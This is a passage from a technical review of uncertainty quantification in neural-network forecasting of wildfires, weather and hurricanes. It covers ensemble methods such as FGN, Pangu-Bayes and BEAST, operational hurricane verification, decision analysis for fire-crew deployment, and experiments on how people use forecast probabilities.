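| Winter precipitation (Schreck and colleagues) | Public reports, 2015 to 2022 | Single network, evidential network | Reliability diagram | About equal |
| River flow (Klotz and colleagues) | 531 American basins | Three mixture networks, MC dropout | Outcomes against predicted percentiles | Mixture networks |
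| El Niño (McAfee and Barnes) | Simulated climate, 1850 to 2100 | Single networks, 100 networks | Expected calibration error | Single networks, until temperature scaling |

No method is best in every test, so Bayes by Backprop's lead on Mediterranean fires does not carry over to other hazards. Differences in tuning explain part of this variation. The plain Bayesian network for thunderstorms kept its ten-minute settings at all lead times, while the evidential networks for heat flow needed a separate search for each quantity. Several studies also chose settings by ranking or F1 score, which can favour a different network from the one with the best probabilities. When researchers spend more effort tuning a new method than its rivals, a lead of a few per cent may reflect the extra tuning.

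If the members' forecasts follow a bell curve, five members estimate the true spread to within about 35%, 20 to within 16% and 100 to within 7%. But the El Niño ensembles had most of their accuracy by 10 to 20 members, so going from the 10 networks in the fire study to the 100 in the storm study probably made only a small difference to the average forecast. The number of members matters more in an ensemble of three, as Funk's results on spreading fires showed.

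The amount of data has a larger effect. In the El Niño study, disagreement between ensemble members and the gain from averaging their predictions both shrank as the training period grew. Ensembles should therefore help more with a few thousand fires than with thousands of simulated years. Data can also determine whether averaging helps or hurts calibration. The fire networks were overconfident, so averaging improved their calibration, while the El Niño networks were already nearly calibrated and averaging made them underconfident.

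Results for MC dropout conflict mostly because the forecast targets differ in kind. In a yes-or-no forecast, dropout only has to reduce overconfidence, and it did that well for thunderstorms. For numerical quantities such as dewpoint or river flow, the network must also estimate, in each run, how widely observations scatter around its prediction. The dewpoint network had no output for this.

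## Global weather models and forecast systems in use

Neural-network ensembles are more established in daily use for weather than for any other hazard. In 2025, forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) consulted one in real time, produced by a model that is partly a deep ensemble. The model's developers had about 40 years of global weather records, far more data than any fire researcher.

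Weather services were running ensembles long before they used neural networks. They run a physics-based model about 50 times, with slightly different estimates of the current weather and small random changes to the equations, because tiny errors at the start grow within days. Neural network ensembles can also vary the starting weather, add random noise inside the network, or use several sets of weights. Only the last method can represent uncertainty about which network is right, and many leading neural weather models have just one set of weights.

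### How FGN produces an ensemble

In 2025, Alet and colleagues introduced Google DeepMind's functional generative network (FGN), which uses both noise and several sets of weights. It consists of four networks, each trained from its own random start. Each network has about 180 million weights and forecasts the global weather six hours ahead on a grid with 28-kilometre cells. It then repeats this step up to day 15, using its own forecast as the next input.

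At every six-hour step, a network draws 32 random numbers from a bell curve and feeds them into its normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside it. The effect is the same as changing the weights slightly:

$$\theta = \theta^* + \Delta\,\varepsilon$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the trained set of central weights, $\varepsilon$ is the list of 32 numbers, and $\Delta$ is a trained matrix that converts them into changes in the weights. Bayes by Backprop also adds transformed noise to central weights, but FGN has no prior and no complexity penalty. Alet and colleagues use this noise to represent aleatoric uncertainty and the four separate networks to represent epistemic uncertainty. Each network produces 14 of the 56 forecasts and runs each of them for all 15 days.

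They trained the networks on the CRPS, making two forecasts, $x_1$ and $x_2$, for each training example. For an observed value $y$, the version of the CRPS they used is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(|x_1-y| + |x_2-y| - |x_1-x_2|\big).$$

The loss is zero if $y$ lies between the two forecasts, and otherwise it is the distance from $y$ to the nearer one. If the forecasts for a town are 18 and 22 degrees, the loss is 0 when the temperature is 21 and 3 when it is 25. A network that ignored the noise would make two identical forecasts, so its loss would always be the full absolute error. If a network scattered its forecasts too widely, both would often fall on the same side of the true value and far from it. The expected loss is lowest when the forecasts vary as much as the weather does.

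The loss scores each place separately, so it doesn't directly reward realistic maps. Separate networks, one for each town, could get a perfect score and still give neighbouring towns unrelated weather. Alet and colleagues think FGN probably avoids this because the same 32 numbers drive all 87 million values in a forecast, so the easiest way to get every place right is to learn how places vary together, though they have no proof. Averaged over areas between 120 and 3,828 kilometres wide, FGN's CRPS was 8.7% better than that of GenCast, the company's earlier diffusion model, so FGN captures much of the dependence between places. Some of its humidity maps contain a faint honeycomb artefact.

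### Results for 2023

Alet and colleagues chose FGN's design using data from 2022, then froze it and tested it on 2023. With 56 forecasts from each model, FGN had a better CRPS than GenCast on 99.9% of the combinations of variable, height and lead time. On average, FGN's CRPS was 6.5% better than GenCast's and 10.8% better than that of the physics-based ensemble from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

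FGN's spread-skill ratio was close to 1 at all lead times, while GenCast's was slightly worse for the first five to seven days. These ratios are global averages, so they can hide cancelling errors like those Dirkson and Buehner found, but FGN's better CRPS makes it unlikely that it achieved its good ratio by being less accurate.

The average of FGN's tropical cyclone tracks was about as accurate three days ahead as GenCast's was two days ahead, and FGN kept this one-day advantage up to about five and a half days. Part of the gain came from FGN's six-hour time steps, because the software that locates cyclones in the forecasts works better on them than on GenCast's 12-hour steps. A version of FGN with 12-hour steps had larger errors than the six-hour version but was still more accurate than GenCast from day two onwards.

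### What the four networks add

The appendix to the FGN paper includes simpler versions of the model, which show how much of the gain came without the deep ensemble.

| Version of FGN | Networks | Size and time step | Average CRPS gain over GenCast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on single steps only | 1 | Same as GenCast | 2.7% |
| Also trained on sequences of up to eight steps | 1 | Same as GenCast | 4.0% |
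| Full model | 4 | Three times as many weights per network, six-hour steps | 6.5% |

A single small network therefore achieved more than half the gain. The other 2.5 percentage points came from using larger networks, shorter steps and four networks instead of one, all changed together. The cyclone tests also don't separate the effects of network size and number, because the best version differed from the others in both. Abe and colleagues found in tests on photographs that one larger network could match an ensemble, so the extra networks may have contributed little.

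Outside researchers can now settle this because Google DeepMind released the code and weights of two FGN-based models in August 2026 (Google DeepMind, *WeatherNext*, 2026). Researchers could compare 56 forecasts from one network with 14 from each of four networks, and calculate how much of the spread comes from differences between the networks.

Training several networks also makes it more likely that one will go wrong. While testing on 2022 data, Alet and colleagues found that one of their networks produced some unstable forecasts, which showed up as unusual amounts of fine detail or smoothness in its average maps. They discarded it and trained a replacement from a new random start, which behaved normally. If kept, the bad network would have supplied a quarter of every ensemble. Selecting networks this way is sensible, but the final spread then represents only the training runs that passed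 inspection. A weather service that retrains such a model every year would need to inspect every network each time.

### Noise alone, or many networks

FourCastNet 3, which Nvidia researchers introduced in 2025, also uses noise and is trained on the CRPS, but it has only one network, so none of its spread can come from differences between networks. It can still be well calibrated in ordinary weather, because training fits the noise to the gap between forecasts and records, which includes some of the network's own errors. But training cannot determine how much wider the spread should be in weather that the records don't contain.

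Mahesh and colleagues (2025) built a huge ensemble, HENS, from 29 deterministic networks that they trained separately. They ran each network from many perturbed starting states, which gave 7,424 forecasts for each day of summer 2023. To make the perturbations, they ran pairs of slightly different forecasts and repeatedly scaled down the difference between them, which leaves the patterns of error that grow fastest.

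With so many members, HENS can sample rare outcomes far more finely than an ensemble of 50. If an extreme event has a 2% probability under the model, an ensemble of 50 has a 36% chance of missing it, while 1,000 members would estimate that probability to within about half a percentage point. But the extra members do not correct errors that all the networks share.

Hu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving sources of uncertainty in AI weather forecasting*, describe HENS as the closest forerunner of their model, Pangu-Bayes. They note that the HENS developers compared the variation within and between networks only after making the forecasts, using a separate statistical model.

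### A Bayesian network for cyclones

Pangu-Bayes gives each weight an independent normal distribution, as in Bayes by Backprop, and uses a second, smaller network to perturb the weather state at each step. Combining eight draws of the weights with six perturbations gives 48 forecasts. Hu and colleagues centred the prior on an already trained deterministic network, much as MOPED does, and multiplied the complexity term in the loss by 0.0001. In the last stage of training they dropped this term and adjusted the weight distributions to improve the CRPS. The final distributions are therefore no longer an approximate posterior in the usual sense and are closer to FGN's noise, which training also fits to the total error.

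Hu and colleagues tested Pangu-Bayes on 90 tropical cyclones from 2023 and report 54% smaller track errors, averaged over comparisons with seven competing systems. Several of these systems are much weaker than the best, so the average overstates the lead over the strongest competitor. The comparison may also favour Pangu-Bayes because its cyclone forecasts started from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. For a forecast that starts at midnight, ERA5 includes observations made up to nine hours later. The researchers took Google's cyclone forecasts from its public website, and those probably started from operational data, which include observations made at most three hours after the start.

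When Pangu-Bayes, GenCast and FGN all started their global forecasts from operational data, Pangu-Bayes predicted near-surface temperature best in the first few days, but FGN was generally more accurate at longer lead times. The spread of Pangu-Bayes's wind forecasts was too small at several lead times.

Hu and colleagues also found that perturbing the weather helped more with forecasting a cyclone's track, while sampling the weights helped somewhat more with forecasting its strength. This is plausible, since large-scale winds steer a cyclone and smaller processes near its centre determine how strong it gets.

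The statistical support is weak, though. For 69 of 88 cyclones (78%), the weather perturbations gave the better track from at least one starting time. If the two sources were equally good and each cyclone had just three independent starting times, this would happen for about 88% of cyclones. The researchers also report larger advantages, such as a 29% smaller track error, but these come from cases they selected because both patterns were present, and they say the figures are not estimates for cyclones in general.

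### A Bayesian network on a supercomputer

Kieckhefen, Gutiérrez Hermosillo Muriedas and colleagues (2026) report in *4D Parallelism Unlocks Exascale Bayesian Neural Networks for High-Fidelity Atmospheric Modeling* that nobody had trained a large Bayesian network for global weather at 28-kilometre resolution before 2026, because it takes so much computing. Their model, BEAST, has 700 million parameters and combines Bayes by Backprop with a 32-number noise input like FGN's. They averaged over 96 samples at each training step, spread across 1,536 graphics chips on the German supercomputer JUPITER.

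Training BEAST took about 11 passes through the data at 25 hours each, or roughly 18,000 chip-days. Training FGN's four networks took about 2,000 chip-days, though on different chips. Once trained, BEAST can make a 15-day forecast in under 20 seconds on four chips.

Kieckhefen and colleagues compared BEAST with FGN and ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 2022 data. They report similar or better scores on four weather variables for forecasts 12 and 24 hours ahead, with much better calibration. Their figures for different ensemble sizes allow a rough check of the calibration. The expected squared error of an average of $M$ independent forecasts is

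$$\text{squared error} = a + \frac{v}{M},$$

where $v$ is the variance of the ensemble and $a$ is the squared error that remains with an unlimited number of members. For temperature near the ground a day ahead, the error was 0.866 degrees with 8 members, 0.839 with 32 and 0.833 with 96. These figures fit a spread of about 0.70 degrees and a remaining error of 0.83, so the spread-skill ratio is about 0.84. The calculation uses global averages, so it is only approximate, but it suggests that BEAST is somewhat overconfident about temperature.

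Increasing the ensemble from 96 to 768 members reduced the error only from 0.833 to 0.832 degrees. As with the El Niño ensembles, most of the gain in accuracy came at smaller ensemble sizes. Larger ensembles are still useful for estimating the probability of rare events.

### How much of the spread comes from the model?

*Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (August 2026) adapts Aardvark Weather, a deterministic model that forecasts directly from satellite, station, ship and balloon measurements. The study adds noise to the part of the model that turns these measurements into a map of the current weather, and MC dropout to the part that steps the map forward in time. Seven draws of noise, each with seven dropout runs, give 49 forecasts.

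The researchers then divided the forecast variance between the two sources. Dropout accounted for 87% of the variance one day ahead and 96% ten days ahead. They treat these shares as upper limits on the contribution of model uncertainty, because part of the dropout spread compensates for noise that is too small. When they retrained the model to prevent this compensation, dropout's share one day ahead fell to about 75%.

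The model draws a new dropout pattern at every daily step, so the effect resembles random changes to the equations of a physics-based model more than doubt about which network is right. Most of this spread is therefore probably not epistemic uncertainty in the usual sense. The researchers chose the 5% dropout rate partly because it gave a good spread-skill ratio, and they acknowledge that a fixed rate cannot respond to the amount of training data.

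To test the split, they withheld data from individual instruments. Without the most influential one, a satellite sounder that measures temperature and moisture, the variance from the noise rose by 66% to 84% over the first four days, while the variance from dropout changed by no more than about 10%. This supports the intended split. But the noise contributes so little that the total variance changed by only −3% to +4%, so a forecaster who saw only the total spread would hardly notice that the satellite data were missing.

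The total spread was about right on average. The spread-skill ratio fell slowly from 1.03 on day one to 0.93 on day ten, with no later correction. The forecasts were less accurate than those of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, with a CRPS 71% worse on day one and 9% to 17% worse by day ten.

The table compares the models. None of the other studies gives a percentage that could be set beside this one.

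| Model | Sources of spread | Share from model uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| FGN | Noise, four networks | Not reported |
| FourCastNet 3 | Noise in one network | None, by design |
| HENS | Perturbed starting states, 29 networks | No single figure |
| Pangu-Bayes | Perturbed weather, sampled weights | No percentage, but the sampled weights gave the wider spread at most lead times |
| BEAST | Noise, sampled weights | Not reported |
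| End-to-end model | Noise in the first part, MC dropout in the second | At most 87% on day 1 and 96% on day 10 |

Even published percentages might not be comparable, because they depend on the order in which the variance is split. Suppose a forecast's variance has three equal parts: one from the weather, one from the model, and one that arises only when both vary, because some versions of the model amplify certain errors in the weather. The model's share is 67% under the end-to-end study's method, which counts the third part as model uncertainty, and 33% under the method of Hu and colleagues, which counts it with the weather.

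Small samples also distort the split. Hu and colleagues have only six perturbations for each set of weights, so the average of the six varies by chance, and their formula counts this variation as model uncertainty. Model uncertainty would appear to make up 14% of the total even in an ensemble that had none. The end-to-end study uses formulas that correct for this.

### Hurricane forecasts in 2025 and 2026

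Tests on past data cannot fully reproduce working conditions. Alet and colleagues note that GenCast's calibration became slightly worse when they moved it from ERA5 to operational data. Google's cyclone model ran live in the 2025 hurricane season, and the NHC used an adjusted version under the code GDMI, according to Hugging Face's *WeatherNext Cyclones*, a developer's page for a converted copy of the model. Google's model builds on FGN and, as Hu and colleagues describe it, combines separately trained networks with noise.

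*Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the average error of the NHC's own 2025 Atlantic track forecasts as 37 kilometres at 12 hours and 300 kilometres at five days. These official forecasts beat nearly every model, but the average of Google's ensemble was slightly better from 12 to 72 hours. In the eastern Pacific, Google's model did especially well from two to five days ahead. The Atlantic comparison leaves out the first two storms because Google's forecasts were not yet available for them.

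The National Weather Service, which includes the NHC, has said that the official forecast surpasses any individual model. That holds for nearly all models, but not for Google's at short range in the Atlantic. In slides on Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025, the service's parent agency, NOAA, instead rated Google's track forecasts as comparable to or slightly better than the official ones.

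Google's hurricane model increased its lead in 2026. *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (Local 10, 2026) gives unofficial figures from James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September, partway through the season. The model's track errors five days ahead were as much as 30% smaller than the NHC's. For wind strength, it only matched the official forecast, and a method that combines several models and corrects for their past errors did best.

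All these figures show that the ensemble average is accurate, but they don't test whether the spread is right. To check the spread, the NHC could test the calibration of the ensemble's probabilities of hurricane-force winds, as it already does for its own forecasts of whether a storm will form. Cangialosi and colleagues report that the two-day formation probabilities were generally well calibrated in 2025, while the seven-day ones were somewhat too low. For tracks, one season would provide limited evidence, because the 240 Atlantic forecasts of 2025 came from a season with only 13 named storms.

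Changes between successive forecasts offer another check. Local 10 notes that Google's track for Hurricane Lowell, which passed Hawaii in September 2026, jumped around far more than the official forecast before settling, although it had the smaller error overall. Some movement is normal, since each run has newer data. If an ensemble's spread is right and it uses its data well, the typical change between two forecasts for the same time is

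$$\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{old}}^2 - \sigma_{\text{new}}^2},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{old}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{new}}$ are the spreads of the two. If the spread in one direction falls from 200 to 190 kilometres, the average track should typically shift by about 62 kilometres. Larger shifts, or repeated swings back and forth, would suggest that the model overreacts to new data or that its spread is too small. This check doesn't require knowing where the storm went.

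Google DeepMind increased its ensemble from 50 forecasts in 2025 to 1,000 in 2026 to capture rare events such as the rapid strengthening of Hurricane Melissa. The larger ensemble makes the estimated probabilities of such events much less noisy, but only comparing them with outcomes can show whether they are accurate.

### ECMWF's AI ensemble and storms that are too weak

ECMWF began issuing forecasts from an AI ensemble in July 2025. A single network, trained on a version of the CRPS, generates the 50 members using noise and perturbed starting states. ECMWF reported gains of up to 20% over its physics-based ensemble on some measures.

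The centre's single AI forecast had smaller tropical cyclone track errors in 2025 than the NHC's official forecast, but its wind strength forecasts had no skill compared with a simple statistical baseline, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). Local 10 blames training that minimises error on coarse data, in which the strongest winds near a storm's centre are too weak. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) confirm in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* that AI models persistently underestimate cyclone strength.

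Their correction cut the error for 2025 storms by a factor of three. So far it applies only to the single forecast, so the AI ensemble may still predict storms that are too weak. The ensemble's spread would not reveal this error because all the members share it. Google's developers dealt with the problem by also training their cyclone model on observed records of nearly 5,000 past storms. Their model uses the same 28-kilometre grid, so better training data can at least partly make up for a coarse grid.

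### Records and storms beyond the training data

Unprecedented events are the hardest test of a model's uncertainty. Alet and colleagues measured FGN's relative economic value for temperatures and winds above the 99.99th percentile for the place, month and time of day. They calculated each threshold from only about 730 values over 24 years, so it is close to the highest of them. FGN matched GenCast on temperatures and beat it on winds. These results are encouraging, but the training data went up to 2022 and may include similar extremes at the same places. The test also measures potential value, which can hide miscalibration.

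In 2025, Zhang and colleagues found that ECMWF's physics-based forecast was consistently more accurate for record-breaking heat, cold and wind than three deterministic AI models, including GraphCast. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated their intensity, and their errors grew as records were broken by larger margins. Training on squared error, which favours averages, could explain part of this. The study did not test ensembles such as FGN.

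Sun and colleagues, also in 2025, tested in a more controlled experiment whether networks can forecast storms stronger than any they have seen. They removed all category 3 to 5 cyclones from the training data, trained versions of FourCastNet, an earlier Nvidia model, on the rest, and tested them on category 5 storms. These versions forecast ordinary global weather as accurately as versions trained on the full data, but they predicted weaker storms in place of the category 5 ones. When the researchers removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model kept some skill there, apparently because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere.

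The failure would be hard to spot in advance because it did not show up in the scores for ordinary weather. A deep ensemble might not help, since every member could make the same mistake. The result for single basins suggests it would be better to add records of similar extremes from other places, as Münchmeyer and colleagues did with earthquakes. For Greek wildfires, that would mean training on fires from hotter and drier countries.

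Kieckhefen and colleagues tested BEAST on a 2022 heatwave and a 2022 cold spell in Europe, and on a 2020 cyclone off Australia. They found that it did as well as or better than ECMWF's single physics-based forecast on the two European events, and that its ensemble enclosed the cyclone's actual track. However, an ensemble average has a built-in advantage over a single forecast in such a test, and three events are too few to show whether an ensemble gives the right probabilities.

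Rapid strengthening of cyclones is rare, and models still forecast it poorly. Hu and colleagues count a forecast as correct if it predicts a rise in wind speed of at least 30 knots within 24 hours and that rise occurs. Of all the cases that Pangu-Bayes predicted or that occurred, only 8% were correct forecasts, even though the model has a dedicated module for wind strength. The average for the competing models was 0.9%.

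### Fire services

ECMWF also runs a global forecast called Probability of Fire, which uses weather, the amount and dryness of vegetation, and likely sources of ignition to estimate where satellites will detect fires. It uses gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up many small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. It is neither a Bayesian neural network nor a deep ensemble. Di Giuseppe and colleagues at ECMWF reported in 2025 that the quality of the input data mattered more to its accuracy than the complexity of the machine-learning method.

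There is no public evidence that any fire agency uses a Bayesian neural network or a deep ensemble in its daily operations, though an agency could be testing one without having published it. The published work on fires consists of the retrospective tests described earlier. None of those networks has a record of live forecasts like the one hurricane forecasters now have for Google's model.

Fire services could benefit from weather ensembles even before they adopt a new fire model. Fire danger rises steeply with wind, so a fire model that uses only the average weather forecast can miss much of the risk. Suppose a model gives a district a 1% chance of fire in light wind, 3% in moderate wind and 15% in strong wind. If half the forecasts in the ensemble have light wind and half have strong wind, the average forecast is moderate wind, which gives 3%. Running the model on each forecast and averaging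 the results gives 8%, which is above the 5% threshold for the standby crew in the earlier example. This accounts for uncertainty about tomorrow's wind, but the 1% and 15% still depend on a single fire model, which may be wrong.

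## Do the estimates improve decisions?

In the wind example, the spread around the average fire probability of 8% made no difference to whether the fire service should put a crew on standby. Disagreement between members can still affect other decisions, such as whether to ask for more information or how many crews a region needs.

### One crew, one district

Take again the five ensemble members that give fire probabilities of 2%, 2%, 10%, 4% and 2%, and the standby crew with its 5% threshold (€2,000 to prevent €40,000 of damage). If member $m$ is right, keeping the crew at home loses $40{,}000\,p_m$ on average. The service doesn't know which member is right, so it averages over them:

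$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_m 40{,}000\,p_m = 40{,}000\,\bar p = 1{,}600.$$

The expected loss is less than €2,000, so the crew stays at home, although one member's forecast of 10% would justify sending it. Five members that all forecast 4% would give the same expected loss and the same choice. The spread among the members doesn't affect the choice because the expected loss is proportional to the probability, and so depends only on their mean forecast.

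The average probability still determines the best choice when there are more options. If a small patrol costs €500 and would prevent €15,000 of the damage, its total expected cost at 4% is €1,500, which makes it the best choice whatever the spread. The average also remains decisive for a service that more strongly dislikes large losses. If the service treats the €40,000 loss as if it were €60,000, its threshold is 3.3% and it sends the full crew, but it still compares that threshold with the average.

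The lecture notes *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) show that anyone who wants the best average outcome needs only the probability of each possible state of the world, given what they have observed. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) makes the related point that people cannot account for epistemic uncertainty when they judge predictions by expected loss.

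The best action under a forecast can still be a bad one if the forecast is wrong. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* stresses that a "Bayes optimal" choice is one that fits the decision-maker's beliefs, however wrong those beliefs are. A service that chose actions this way using uncorrected scores from a network trained on undersampled data would send crews nearly everywhere.

### When disagreement changes the choice

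The calculation assumes that the service has to decide now, with no chance to learn more. Suppose it can phone a ranger instead. If the 10% member is right, the ranger reports unusually dry vegetation 80% of the time, and if one of the other four is right, 20% of the time. After a "dry" report, the 10% member has an even chance of being right, the average probability rises to 6.25%, and the service sends the crew. After a normal report, the average falls to 2.9% and the crew stays at home. The expected cost is

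$$0.32 \times 2{,}000 + 0.68 \times 1{,}176 = 1{,}440,$$

which is €160 less than without the call. If all five members had forecast 4%, the same call would have been worth nothing, because the ranger's report helps only by showing which member is right.

A large spread does not guarantee that a call to a ranger is worthwhile. If the members forecast 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%, they disagree widely, but every forecast is high enough to justify sending the crew. A service with only a few rangers to consult should therefore start with the districts where the members' forecasts fall on both sides of its threshold for sending a crew. A ranger may also have information that none of the members use, such as news of a festival in the forest, so a call can be useful even where the members agree.

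The same reasoning applies to collecting data. Researchers often look for new training records where the epistemic part of the entropy is largest. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* describes this as useful, but not the best guide for someone who mainly wants better predictions. *Targeted Active Learning for Bayesian Decision-Making* (2021) instead calculates the probability that each action is the best one and chooses new data based on the uncertainty about that. In the first example, the five members give an 80% chance that keeping the crew at home is best and a 20% chance that sending it is. The members that range from 20% to 60% give a 100% chance that sending the crew is best, so more records for that district would not change the choice.

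Kondylatos and colleagues found that their networks were more uncertain about fires than about non-fires, and suggested training on more fires. Their sample already includes every fire in Mesogeos, so more fires would have to come from other regions, later years or fires under 30 hectares.

A service may also distrust the probabilities, for example in heat beyond any on record. Instead of averaging the members, it can use a minimax rule, which picks the action with the smallest worst-case expected loss. If any of the five members could be right, keeping the crew at home has an expected loss of up to €4,000, while sending it costs €2,000 whichever member is right. Under this rule, the service therefore sends the crew. If the 4% average was right, sending the crew costs €400 more on average than keeping it at home.

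The weakness of this rule is that it depends on the size of the ensemble. Suppose that in a quiet district each member independently has a 2% chance of exceeding the threshold. The service would then send a crew on about 10% of days with five members and on about 87% with 100 members. It can reduce this effect by using a high percentile of the members' forecasts instead of the maximum. It can also take a weighted average of the mean forecast and the worst case. In the first example, this average exceeds 5% once the worst case gets more than a sixth of the weight. The forecast doesn't determine the right weight, so the service has to choose it.

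### Fires across a whole region

Disagreement matters most when a service plans for many cells at once. Suppose the expected number of fires in a region next week is 10. If the cells burn independently, the number of fires follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, so the standard deviation from chance alone is $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2 fires.

Now suppose the ensemble members disagree about how dangerous the week is. Each member's map adds up to its own expected total $T_m$, and these totals have a standard deviation of 50% of their mean, or 5 fires. With $\bar T$ for the mean of the totals, the variance of the number of fires is

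$$\bar T + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (T_m - \bar T)^2 = 10 + 25 = 35,$$

so the standard deviation is about 5.9.

Chance errors in different cells tend to cancel, because a cell that unexpectedly burns does not make the others more likely to burn. A model that overstates the danger everywhere makes the same error in every cell, so its errors add up. Model error therefore accounts for a larger share of the variance as the expected number of fires grows.

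| Expected fires | Standard deviation from chance | From model disagreement | Combined | Share of variance from disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 2.4% |
| 10 | 3.2 | 5 | 5.9 | 71% |
| 1,000 | 32 | 500 | 501 | 99.6% |

If the 10 expected fires are spread evenly over a million cells, disagreement makes up only about 0.00025% of the variance in each cell. The service could therefore wrongly conclude from a map of epistemic uncertainty by cell that it can ignore model error, which is the main source of uncertainty about the week's total.

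The difference affects how many crews the region needs. Suppose each fire needs one crew and planners want enough crews for 95% of such weeks. If only chance varies the number of fires, 15 crews are enough. If the true expected total also varies, with the same 50% spread and a gamma distribution (a skewed curve that cannot fall below zero), the region needs 21. The probability of 20 or more fires rises from about 0.3% to about 7%.

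Forecasters have to add up each ensemble member's map separately and compare the totals to see how uncertain the total is. They can't get this from the average probability map or from a map of the spread in each cell. If one member's probabilities are too high in forests and too low in scrubland, its errors partly cancel in the total, and the cell-by-cell spreads don't show this.

Real totals can vary more than in this example, because the ensemble members can share an error and one dry thunderstorm can start a dozen fires.

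### Ignoring the most uncertain forecasts

Kondylatos and colleagues recommend using uncertainty to decide which forecasts to trust. A fire service might, for example, require an F1 score of at least 0.85. The study's best network reaches that score on the test data once the most uncertain 20% of forecasts are discarded. The service could therefore set a cutoff at that level of uncertainty and rely only on forecasts below it.

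Discarding a fifth of the test samples adds 7.5 points to F1, but the discarded samples contain a disproportionate number of fires. The test has 4,107 samples, so about 821 were discarded. Discarding fires and non-fires in proportion would have removed about 274 of the 1,369 fires. The table shows what would happen if half of the discarded samples were fires, assuming equal precision and recall on the remaining samples.

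| | All forecasts | Most uncertain 20% ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Fires among the forecasts used | 1,369 | 958 |
| F1 on the forecasts used | 0.785 | 0.86 |
| Fires correctly predicted | 1,123 | 824 |
| Share of all fires correctly predicted | 82% | 60% |
| F1 if ignored fires count as missed | 0.785 | 0.71 |

Discarding the uncertain forecasts improves the network's score, but a service that does nothing in those places misses about 300 more fires. Even if this had excluded only 274 fires, F1 over all the fires could not have exceeded about 0.78, whatever the balance of precision and recall. Doing nothing where the forecasts are uncertain is therefore worse, by the study's own measure, than using every forecast.

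In the district example, discarding the 1,000 high-danger days improved the average Brier score. But a service that ignored those forecasts would keep its crews at home on those days. This would raise its total cost from €5.6 million to €12 million, the same as with no forecast. When every probability is below 50%, total uncertainty is highest in the most dangerous places, so a service that ignores the forecasts with the most total uncertainty ignores those places.

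Kondylatos and colleagues warn that excluding uncertain forecasts may lead to missed fires in vulnerable areas, and say that services should combine the forecasts with live data or expert systems. Their advice makes more sense as a way to choose which cases an expert should check. But if half of the Mesogeos grid is land, there are about four million land cells to forecast each day, and referring a fifth of them would mean roughly 800,000 checks. No duty officer could do that many, so a service would have to group cells into districts and refer only the districts where an expert's check could change what the service does.

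The cutoff also applies only to the network it was set for. Kondylatos and colleagues found that the range of uncertainty differed between methods, so a service would need to set a new cutoff whenever it changed its model, and probably after retraining it.

### Experiments with people

Psychologists have tested in the laboratory whether people make better decisions when they see probabilities. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) reports experiments from Susan Joslyn's group at the University of Washington. In one, 304 students managed a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. On each of 120 nights, they could spend $1,000 on salt or risk a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing, so salting had the lower expected cost when the probability of freezing was above about 17%. Participants were paid according to their results, typically up to $10.

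Some participants saw only a temperature forecast. Others also saw the probability of freezing, that probability expressed as a frequency ("20 out of 100 days like this"), or advice on whether to salt, which followed the 17% rule exactly. LeClerc compared each participant's decisions with the best possible ones, using expected costs so that luck did not affect the results.

| Forecast shown | Expected cost above the best possible, per night |
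|---|---|
| Temperature only | $330 |
| Temperature and advice | $293 |
| Temperature and probability | $223 |
| Temperature and frequency | $205 |

Participants who saw a probability lost about a third less than those who saw only the temperature, and they trusted the forecasts more. The advice did not significantly improve results, although anyone who always followed it would have made the best possible decision every night. When LeClerc doubled the forecast errors, every group did worse, but the groups with probabilities or frequencies saw their results worsen less.

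These figures come only from participants who saw the more accurate forecasts first. The type of forecast made no significant difference among those who saw the less accurate ones first. The benefit may therefore depend on people's early experience with a forecast, which matters for a fire service trying a new system.

At probabilities between 10% and 23%, participants who saw the probability also failed to salt when they should have more often than those who saw only the temperature. Few worked out the break-even point, and only two of the 155 participants who saw a probability or a frequency described comparing the cost of salt with the penalty. Those who saw probabilities and reported a threshold for salting gave an average of about 31%, nearly twice the best value.

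In a second experiment, LeClerc tested how 294 participants responded to a rare event, a possible drop to 0°F (−18°C) or below on one night. A special salt cost $2,000 and would prevent a $12,000 penalty if the drop occurred. Some participants saw the probability of the drop, and some saw how many times greater its odds were than on a typical winter night. The table gives the share of each group that used the special salt.

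| Probability of the plunge | Temperature and probability | Temperature and relative odds | Temperature only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 41% | 28% |
| 17% | 17% | 65% | 38% |
| 24% | 18% | 91% | 74% |
| 31% | 29% | 91% | 83% |

Seeing the probability made people much less likely to protect the roads, even when protection was clearly worthwhile. LeClerc concludes that relative odds suit rare, extreme events but can make people overcautious, because 41% of people used the special salt when the probability was 10%, below the 17% threshold.

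That threshold looks too high. The forecast for that night was between 2°F and 6°F, so the roads needed at least ordinary salt, which cost $1,000. The special salt cost only $1,000 more and could save $12,000, which puts the break-even point at about 8%. By this calculation, the 41% made the right choice, and the people who saw probabilities did even worse than LeClerc's analysis implies.

On the one night when the probability was 24%, the average expected cost was about $3,540 for people who saw the probability, $2,490 for those who saw only the temperature and $2,170 for those who saw relative odds, assuming that everyone who skipped the special salt used ordinary salt. On the other 59 nights, the probability group spent about $51 a night less than the temperature group, or $3,000 in total. The probability group therefore spent less than the temperature group over the whole winter, but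 a larger penalty on the 24% night could have reversed that.

This problem is worse for fire services, because a probability of 5% is far below the thresholds people reported. Forecasters could instead state the probability, the relative risk and the service's threshold together, for example "a 6% chance of fire, 20 times the usual rate for this date, and above your 5% threshold for sending a crew". LeClerc's experiments did not test this combination.

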